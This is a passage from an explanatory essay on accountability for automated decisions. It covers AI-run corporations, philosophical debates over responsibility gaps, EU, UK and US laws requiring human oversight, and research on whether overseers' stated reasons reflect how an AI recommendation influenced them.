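2. The owners give a secret master key to an AI manager. The manager can issue limited permissions to other AI systems, for example to spend up to $100, and can withdraw them.
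3. Banks and customers check each action against the registry. Whatever an AI system does with a valid permission counts as the company's act, so the company cannot blame one of its agents.
4. The company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. If it causes harm, a court can take its money, stock and other assets, including the funds it needs to buy computing power.
5. The owners can lose everything they put into the company, but by default they owe nothing more.

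The threat in the fourth step can work on an AI system that feels no fear. An agent that pursues a goal needs money and computing power to reach it, so it has a reason to avoid acts that would make the company lose them. For the same reason, the manager should share control only with systems whose goals match its own. The threat deters an agent only if it expects the penalty to set back its goal more than the harmful act would advance it. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law would eventually have to make registration compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated car had no chance to check the AI's credentials.

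An A-corp could face a sanction and pay compensation, which a retrained model cannot. Explaining its decisions would be harder. The keys record which AI system authorised an action and who gave it permission, but not why the system chose that action. To learn why, a court would have to rely on the model's own account or on outside testing.

### Would the company shield its owners?

People might put a risky AI agent inside a company with little money and abandon the company if the agent does damage. Suppose an A-corp holds $50,000 and its agents cause $400,000 of harm. The victims can collect at most $50,000 from the company, and they bear the remaining $350,000 unless a court can make the owners or an insurer pay. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, whom Arbel and colleagues cite as an opponent, has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because they would be useful mostly for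 crime. Some statutes stop defendants from blaming the AI.

Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability has exceptions. Courts can already make owners pay personally if they gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners who order the wrongdoing are liable too, as is anyone who negligently or deliberately created the harmful system. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if owners turned out to be escaping liability too easily. Leibo and colleagues add that the present system has a similar weakness, since owners can already argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what their agents did.

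That leaves harm that no human could practicably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues think making the owner pay would deter nothing in such cases and may be unfair. But an owner who expected to pay might have bought more insurance or decided not to run the agent. They also treat liability mainly as a way to influence behaviour, when the victims still have $350,000 of losses. Compulsory insurance of the kind Leibo and colleagues suggest could cover those losses without anyone being found at fault.

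## If no human made the decision, is anyone morally responsible for it?

Some philosophers think that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

### Why a learning machine may leave nobody to blame

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. An operator who uses a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, people who burn down their house with a candle are to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

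Nobody can write a manual that predicts everything a machine will do if it keeps learning. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer wrote a suitable algorithm, but the vehicle chose its route from experience it gathered after landing. The control condition fails because no human steered the vehicle, and the epistemic condition fails because no human could have predicted what it would do.

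Neural networks make prediction harder because a network's knowledge is spread across numerical weights that programmers can't read directly and can only probe with tests. A system that learns by trial and error while in use must make some mistakes to improve, so its designers have to permit them. Matthias doesn't think a human checker can always fill the gap. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, so there is nobody to verify each diagnosis, and the program would be unnecessary if there were.

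Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which no one can justly be held responsible. He proposed criteria for holding machines legally but not morally responsible in *From coder to creator* (2009).

The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after release. If the benefits agency's system stopped learning before deployment, engineers can test the exact version that decides claims and measure how often it is wrong, although they can't test every combination of facts that 100,000 claimants might present. Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He argues that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no error, so it can't settle who is responsible. Several of his critics think a known risk of error is what makes someone responsible.

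### Four gaps at the benefits agency

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four problems. The benefits agency could have all four.

| Gap | What is missing | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | The engineers and managers took reasonable care, and none of them could have predicted that the system would count this gift as income. |
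| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own conduct to one another | A caseworker who passes on the refusal cannot tell the claimant why it seemed right. |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its actions to a forum | A parliamentary committee asks how the system identifies income, and the contractor that built it refuses to say. |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | An engineer works hard on the error rate but never thinks it part of the job to ask what a wrong refusal does to a family. |

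The public accountability gap has real precedents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

Only the culpability gap requires that nobody be at fault. The committee would still lack an explanation if everyone knew that a careless engineer had caused the error, and it could get a full explanation of an error that was nobody's fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that a large bureaucracy with simple software can produce these gaps even without machine learning.

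### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies to Matthias and Sparrow by asking what a responsible person has to control. Himmelreich counts a person as controlling an outcome if there is an order they could give for which two things are true:

1. If they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

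A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region controls whether anyone there is at risk of being bombed. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control to make the commander answerable for taking that risk, even though the commander does not control whether the weapon bombs a particular target. In a similar situation, the weapon might have bombed a different one.

Two further cases support this. In the first, a killer uses a machine that picks one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. In the second, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, but the climber and a ranger die. The leader may deserve no blame, but still has to justify the decision to attempt the rescue.

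*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, makes a similar point about a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but knew one was possible and chose to drive. The chapter concedes that a gap can remain if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Wrong refusals are easy to foresee, because anyone who automates benefit decisions knows the system will turn down some people who qualify.

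These comparisons don't fully fit the benefits agency. Himmelreich limits the argument to choices in which using the system creates a risk of harm and not using it doesn't. The killer could have left the machine switched off, and the driver could have taken a bus. The agency has no harmless option, because its caseworkers make even more mistakes than its AI system. The head of the agency chose between two risks, which may fall on different people. A forum can ask the head to justify that choice, but the system's lower error rate is a good justification. The head is therefore answerable for the risk because they controlled it, but that control isn't enough to show that they deserve blame.

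### Would a gap be a bad thing?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that responsibility gaps are common and asks why they would matter. Königs imagines an engineer who deploys an unpredictable self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks. If the vehicle injures someone, the engineer is plainly to blame, however independently it behaved. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone involved took proper care. Königs challenges people who believe in such gaps to describe careful conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine caused the harm but not if an autonomous one did.

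Critics fear that if no one can justly be blamed for some decisions, people will stop taking care. Königs replies that anyone who stops taking care can justly be blamed, so people still have a reason to take care. Königs adds that it might be fair to make people pay for damage they caused even if they did nothing blameworthy.

This reply works only if people can tell what proper care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, criticising an earlier argument of this type, object that lawyers are still debating whether they can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. To avoid the complications of shared work, Königs also assumes that one engineer designs, builds and operates the whole vehicle. If forty people at the agency each skip one minor check, the system may turn out bad even though no single lapse deserves much blame.

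Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denies that there is a gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes his alternative as forward-looking, corrective responsibility. Applied to the agency, this means its staff would have a duty to reverse the refusal and stop the system from counting gifts as income, whether or not anyone was at fault. If responsibility means a duty to put things right, there need be no gap. But Matthias was asking whether it is fair to hold anyone responsible for what the machine has already done, and a duty to repair the damage doesn't answer that question.

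In a more recent objection, *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that people confuse two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without step-by-step instructions. For Immanuel Kant, autonomy was a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law, which no current AI system has. Saying that a system "acted autonomously" can therefore seem to explain a failure fully while hiding several human choices. In this case, people decided which bank records the system would read, what would count as income, and that refusals would be sent without anyone at the agency reading them first.

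This is a good reason to reject "the system decided" as the agency's final answer. It is a weaker reply to Matthias, who uses "autonomous" in the engineers' sense and says his argument doesn't depend on whether machines are really intelligent. We can learn whom to question by finding the human choices behind a refusal, but that doesn't show that any of those people chose badly. Medsker and Virmani themselves accept that no individual fully controls what such systems do.

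### Answerable without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can owe an answer for a harm even if they did nothing wrong. By an answer Kiener means the reasons that seemed to justify what they did, which is more than a witness's report of what happened. Kiener's theory of "strict moral answerability" holds that a person is answerable for a harm if two clauses are both true:

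1. **Causation:** the person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. **Obligation:** the person already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

Neither clause mentions fault, intention or the ability to foresee the particular harm. Kiener illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver caused the death, and all drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people. The child's parents can therefore demand an answer, even if they already know that the driver took every precaution. The driver should acknowledge their involvement, describe the care they took, and assure the parents that the death was not due to indifference. A few sentences may be enough. Shoemaker argues that the driver does not owe an answer, because the accident reflects no judgement that the driver would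 defend or has reason to change.

Kiener's argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. Parents who had reason to take their children to the beach today, and didn't, now have reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The lorry driver took every precaution that could reasonably be expected, but the precautions didn't prevent the death. Answering to the child's parents is part of the next best thing the driver can do. Dismissing the death as bad luck would show disrespect and hurt them further. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a conclusive argument. A critic could agree that walking away would be callous but say that the driver owes the parents kindness, not an answer for the death.

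Strict answerability, like strict liability, does not require fault, but its consequences differ. A strictly liable company must pay even if it proves that it took every possible care. Under Kiener's theory, the same proof can protect someone from blame and from having to pay compensation, but they still have a duty to answer.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener then replaces the lorry with a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally misclassifies a brief gap in fog as safe conditions. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and neither person was at fault.

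Kiener argues that a person either is answerable for a harm or isn't, which conflicts with the view that each person bears responsibility in proportion to their causal contribution. If two assassins shoot a man and it takes both bullets to kill him, each must answer for his death, not for half of it. Adding more people does not reduce each person's responsibility. Kiener accepts that a larger contribution may create a stronger duty to answer, or make someone the right person to ask first. The causation clause excludes people who did not contribute to the harm, such as the designer of a faulty backup system that would have caused the same crash but never came into operation.

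At the benefits agency, the official who defined income, the engineer who wrote the code that sorts bank payments, the tester who approved it and the manager who put it into use all contributed to the refusal, and all had some obligation to guard against wrong refusals. Kiener therefore thinks AI makes many people responsible, whereas Matthias thinks no one is.

Assigning responsibility runs into the problem of many hands, which Bovens described in large organisations. The Cambridge handbook chapter illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was already unstable. Several people were responsible, but it was very hard to establish who was responsible for what, and how much.

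Kiener acknowledges a dilemma. Too many people are involved to hold all of them answerable, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. If 40 people helped to build and run the agency's system and it wrongly refused 1,000 claimants a year, those claimants could make 40,000 demands for an answer. Kiener suggests that someone could volunteer to answer, so that nobody is singled out unfairly.

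A second problem, besides the number of people, is that each of the 40 might sincerely describe the care they took without any of them knowing why the system counted the gift as income. Kiener says that answering does not require a detailed explanation of what happened, so all 40 could satisfy the theory without helping the tribunal understand what went wrong. Their answers might show the claimant respect without correcting the error.

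One of Bovens's options, calling the agency itself to account, avoids much of this. Questioning the agency is not arbitrary, because it issued the refusal, and it can order its staff and contractors to piece together what happened. Matthias has also turned his attention to organisations, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### An impossibility theorem

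Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove that responsibility sometimes cannot be fully divided among the individuals involved. They model people and AI systems as a network whose members influence one another. For each type of outcome *o*, member *i* receives a share of responsibility, written ρᵢ(o). They propose four axioms for a legitimate division:

1. **Attributability:** if ρᵢ(o) > 0, then CEᵢ(o) > 0. Only members whose actions have a causal effect (CE) on the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
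2. **Foreseeability bound:** ρᵢ(o) ≤ κᵢ(o). A member's share cannot exceed κ, the probability of the outcome given what that member did and knew.
3. **Non-vacuity:** ρᵢ(o) ≥ τ for at least one member, where τ is a minimum above zero. Somebody must bear a significant share.
4. **Completeness:** Σρᵢ(o) = 1. The shares must add up to the whole.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI systems, such as a doctor who corrects a diagnostic system that then adapts to the corrections. Each AI system has two scores between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the smallest product of these two scores among the AI systems in such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of a loop can foresee the outcomes it generates with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest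 loop has *n* members, their shares can therefore total at most n(1 − Λ). No division satisfies all four axioms when this is less than 1, which happens when

Λ > 1 − 1/n.

This threshold is called the Accountability Horizon, and with three members it is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 0.9. The axioms rule out assigning the remaining tenth to anyone. Better audits can't change this unless they also make the AI systems less autonomous.

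The most natural objection is to the foreseeability bound, which limits a person's responsibility for an outcome to how likely they could foresee it to be. Himmelreich's random killer knew that the first victim had a 50% chance of dying, so the bound would make the killer at most half responsible for that death and nobody responsible for the other half. Describing the outcome as "one of the two victims dies", which was certain, would avoid this. But the agency's managers' outcome could then be described as "some eligible claimants are refused", which they could also foresee. Kiener would have to reject the bound too, because the lorry driver is fully answerable for a death that was very unlikely.

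Someone who thinks gaps are harmless could instead reject completeness and accept that a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that this leaves a gap in governance, though they suggest that assigning responsibility to groups might avoid the problem. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

The claim that foresight cannot exceed 1 − Λ is also doubtful. When Λ is 1, the claim implies that members must give the outcome a probability of zero. But someone with no information about how a coin will land still gives heads a probability of one half. Similarly, people who know little about what an AI system will do can still think a bad result quite likely.

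Even if the theorem is sound, it does not apply when the benefits agency sends refusals without anyone looking at the case, because there is then no feedback loop that includes a person. Where there is such a loop, no one outside it bears responsibility for its outcomes under the model. A manager who approved the system and then left it to run would therefore bear none, even though the refusals would not have happened without that approval.

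## When does the law insist that a human decide?

Philosophers disagree about who is to blame when no human made a decision, but some legislators have required a human to take part. Their rules differ in what the person must do, when, and for what purpose. A person's involvement may serve one purpose well and another not at all.

### Article 22 and the credit score

The best-known requirement is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision, such as a refusal of benefits, has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract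 and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene, so the human's role is mainly to provide a hearing and redress.

European data protection authorities anticipated that an agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker click "approve" on every refusal. In guidance quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), they ask for more than a "token gesture" and want the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

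The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned down a loan applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it merely supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

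An analysis on the legal website Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out two of the court's arguments. The first relied on a finding by the German court that referred the case that banks refuse applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". The second relied on people's right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant that information, and the bank would not have it. The ruling therefore places the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which knows how the score works.

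The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody objects.

Suppose a contractor scores claims for the benefits agency, and caseworkers refuse 98% of those with low scores. By the court's reasoning, the contractor has probably made the decision, even though a caseworker signs each letter. But the court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that caseworkers simply followed the scores. If the scores are right 97% of the time, a caseworker who investigated every claim thoroughly would also agree with nearly all the scores. To tell whether caseworkers had made their own decisions, a forum would need to know what they read and whether they could have reached a different answer.

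Article 22 may become less strict. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed letting organisations rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

### Britain moves the human to the appeal

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now fully automate most significant decisions if it does four things:

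1. It tells people about the decisions it has made about them.
2. It lets them make representations.
3. It lets them obtain human intervention.
4. It lets them contest the result.

Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. A British agency could therefore automate a decision about income more easily than one about disability.

The law's purposes are still redress and a hearing, but a human now usually becomes involved only after the decision, and only on request. If an agency wrongly refused 1,000 claimants and 200 asked for human review, the other 800 would not get it. But a reviewer who hears from a claimant learns things that someone skimming the file might miss, such as that a payment was a gift.

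These rules don't apply to a decision if there was "meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act doesn't define this phrase, though ministers can issue regulations on what qualifies. In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, under the draft that person should have real authority, understand the system's output and be able to override it. The consultation closed in May, but the ICO still called its guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising published on 13 November 2026.

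Many organisations seem to misjudge whether their decisions count as automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026, according to *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, from the legal publisher Chambers. Many described their tools as support for human decisions. But the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

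The 2025 Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have looked at the case but didn't.

### The AI Act's overseer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both how developers build AI systems and how organisations use them. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include some that control access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The benefits agency's system would belong in this category.

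Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are running. The design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
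- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that this duty and the developer's must work together, because binding only one party would defeat the purpose of human oversight.

Article 14 requires an overseer who can stop the system, but it generally doesn't require a human to approve each decision. The one exception is when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses if the law treats it as disproportionate. An agency that satisfied Article 14 could therefore still break Article 22 of the GDPR by sending out refusals that nobody had considered.

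The stated aim of human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer is therefore a safeguard against error, and Article 14 does not oblige that person to explain a refusal to the claimant. Article 86 covers explanations separately and places that duty on the deployer.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations.

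Systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030. If the agency began using its system in 2026 and left it largely unchanged, claimants could wait four years for the overseer that Article 14 describes.

### Only a clinician may say no

Some American states come much closer to the rule on the IBM page. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, so signing denials without reading them would not comply.

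Other states have similar laws. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review denials based on medical necessity, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. These laws have limited reach because states generally can't regulate employers' self-funded health plans.

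The clinician's main job is to prevent wrongful denials. Under SB 1120, software can approve a treatment on its own, but only a clinician can refuse one. This difference is deliberate, since a wrong refusal may harm the patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The requirement also partly achieves what Susienka wanted, because someone has to consider what the refusal means for a particular patient. But the clinician need never speak to the patient, and usually works for or is paid by the insurer.

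These laws are based on the assumption that clinicians make fewer wrongful denials than software would. A California insurer could not let software decide even if it made fewer, no matter how strong the evidence. This ban is easier to defend if the clinician is required out of respect for the patient than if the only purpose is to prevent mistakes.

### Can people do what these rules ask?

Green examined 41 policies from around the world that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by machines alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the policies share two flaws.

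The first problem is that these laws assume abilities people lack. Studies suggest that people working with algorithms are poor at judging when an output is wrong, so they accept bad advice and override good advice. Suppose the benefits agency's overseers catch half of the system's 3,000 annual errors but wrongly reverse 2% of its 97,000 correct decisions. They would remove 1,500 errors and add 1,940, raising the total to 3,440. Telling overseers about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, helps only if awareness changes what they do.

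The second flaw follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty system look safe, and lets the agency and the developer shift responsibility to whoever was assigned to oversee it. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why adding a reviewer may miss the real fault. The government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year to calculate how much welfare they had supposedly been overpaid, and demanded the money back unless they could prove the calculation wrong. Constantino suggests that proper human oversight might have prevented the harm, and it might have if officials had checked what people actually earned each fortnight. But an official who checked only the arithmetic would have confirmed the same false debts.

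Green would therefore make agencies justify a system before they use it, in two stages. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It could test the oversight by giving overseers claims whose correct outcomes are already known and checking whether they correct more errors than they introduce. The public would then review the agency's case and have to approve it through a democratic process. This changes who has to answer for the system, because the agency must defend its choice while the public can still reject it.

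This proposal makes it easy to overlook the harm caused by delay. Each year the invented agency spends seeking approval, its caseworkers make 5,000 more mistakes than the system would. Democratic approval also does not guarantee a fair system. The Netherlands had legislation for SyRI, which combined personal records to identify people who might commit welfare fraud. Constantino recounts that a court found it breached human rights, partly because the government would not reveal how it worked. Green could reply that a vote on a secret system is not the informed review the proposal requires.

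### Which job is the human doing?

Green's evidence counts most heavily against using people to catch errors. The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers want people in automated systems for many other reasons, and they identify nine roles.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or adapt a decision to unusual facts |
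| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has done something |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence |
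| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

These roles need different people and working conditions. The best person to correct the agency's system might be a statistician who looks for patterns across thousands of refusals and never meets a claimant. Someone in the dignitary role has to meet the claimant, or at least hear from them, and needs time to listen. Friction may require only a rule that each refusal is held for 48 hours before it goes out.

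Crootof, Kaminski and Price think lawmakers often add a human without deciding what role that person should fill. Lawmakers see that a machine is weak at a task humans do well, so they add a human and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. The professors call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person who is good at judging claims may be bad at watching a machine judge them, and the handover between the two can cause problems. The professors want lawmakers to decide which role they need filled and then regulate the whole system of people and machines so that someone can fill it.

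Green's criticism that people are poor at detecting errors is a serious problem for Article 14, whose overseer exists to prevent harm. It is less damaging to the British right to human intervention, because a reviewer with one disputed claim and the claimant's own evidence has an easier task than an overseer scanning hundreds of files a day. The criticism also does little to show that nobody should listen to the claimant.

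Accountability is the most troubling of the nine roles because a person can fill it without being able to fill any of the others. An overseer who can't spot the system's errors and has no time to hear claimants can still be disciplined when a refusal proves wrong. If lawmakers mainly want someone to be liable, they can hold the organisation liable instead, through product liability or rules such as California's AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

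## Do the reasons given by a human who signs off explain the decision?

If an overseer has to sign every refusal, the claimant has someone to ask for reasons, but even an honest overseer may give reasons that don't explain the refusal.

Suppose the benefits agency's system recommends refusing the claimant who received a gift. The overseer glances at the bank statement, sees a large payment and signs. Months later a tribunal asks why, and the overseer says the payment looked like wages. But if the system had recommended paying the claim, the overseer might have glanced at the same statement, assumed the payment was a gift and signed just as readily. If so, the recommendation settled the outcome, and the overseer's explanation is a post hoc rationalization, a reason given afterwards that did not produce the decision. The overseer may sincerely believe the explanation, so the tribunal can't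 detect the rationalization by checking whether the overseer is lying.

### Sincere reasons that are wrong

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often can't tell what has influenced them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes one of their experiments, in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that position had mattered.

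In another of the 1977 experiments, students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the effect. Students who had read the shorter version predicted much the same when they saw the missing passage. Those who had read the full version therefore seem to have reported what would plausibly move a reader, rather than what had moved them. If overseers explain their decisions in the same way, a tribunal will learn little from them that an experienced colleague couldn't have guessed.

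Critics have disputed the statistics in several of these studies, and a reanalysis of one found that participants had some knowledge of what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson didn't claim that people are always wrong about their reasons.

Later experiments created cases in which the stated reasons could not be the real ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when later reports of suspicion are included. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Some participants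 praised features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call giving invented reasons without intending to deceive "confabulation". Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

Choice blindness also affects moral opinions, not only choices people may care little about, such as which of two strangers is more attractive. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey that secretly reversed some of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had just stated.

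Wu's own experiment comes closer to an overseer's work. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one, a task that developers use to train AI models. Four times per person, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for giving "specific and accurate information", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

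An agency's software might similarly show an overseer the word "refuse" and a box for entering the reasons. But Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar text for strangers. About 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps, and some may have noticed one without bothering to object. An official who must defend a refusal to a tribunal has more reason to object. The experiments show that people can sincerely defend a decision they didn't make, but not how often officials do so.

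### Writing reasons for an AI system's advice

An agency could require overseers to write down their reasons, in the hope of making them think. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this on 129 university students. Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight suggestions from an AI model, GPT-4.1. Four of the suggestions were deliberately bad, for example because they cited invented references or recommended irrelevant data. Students who only had to accept or reject suggestions accepted 65% of the bad ones. Students who also had to justify each decision accepted 41%, and they did not accept fewer of the good ones.

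Requiring reasons therefore helped, but students still accepted two-fifths of the bad suggestions and wrote a justification each time. Tao and colleagues found that students often put little thought into these justifications. If overseers behaved similarly, a tribunal reading their files would find a written reason for every decision, including the wrong ones.

Written reasons may also fail to mention the AI system. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) sorted the reasons people gave for decisions, such as whether to donate to a charity, after an AI agent had advised them. Most people cited practical matters or their own preferences, and fewer mentioned the agent. This doesn't prove that the agent had changed their minds, since some would have donated anyway. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which studied moral judgements, concludes that an AI system's reasoning can influence people while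 giving them a false sense of objectivity.

The benefits agency could directly measure how much the system's recommendation influences overseers. It could show 400 old claims to two groups of overseers, telling one group that the system recommended refusal and the other that it recommended payment. If the first group refused 80% of the claims and the second refused 20%, the recommendation would have made a difference of 60 percentage points, whatever reasons the overseers wrote down. This would show that many of their explanations left out the main influence on the outcome, but not whether the explanation for any particular refusal did.

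### "The system said so"

An overseer might instead admit to having followed the system. Brand and Nannini (2023) raise a philosophical objection to this in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*. They argue that people act as agents only when they know the reasons for an action and adopt them as their own. A bank employee does this by checking an applicant's income against their debts and lending because the applicant can afford to repay. An employee who approves an opaque system's recommendation can say only that "the AI said so". On this view, the employee is acting as an instrument of the system.

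Brand and Nannini connect this to what the bank owes the applicant. They think a moral duty holds between people who could imagine changing places and who can share reasons with each other. An AI system can't take part in such a relationship, so the employee has to, and that requires having reasons to share. They propose that the system explain its recommendation, so that the employee can accept the explanation as a good reason or reject it as a bad one.

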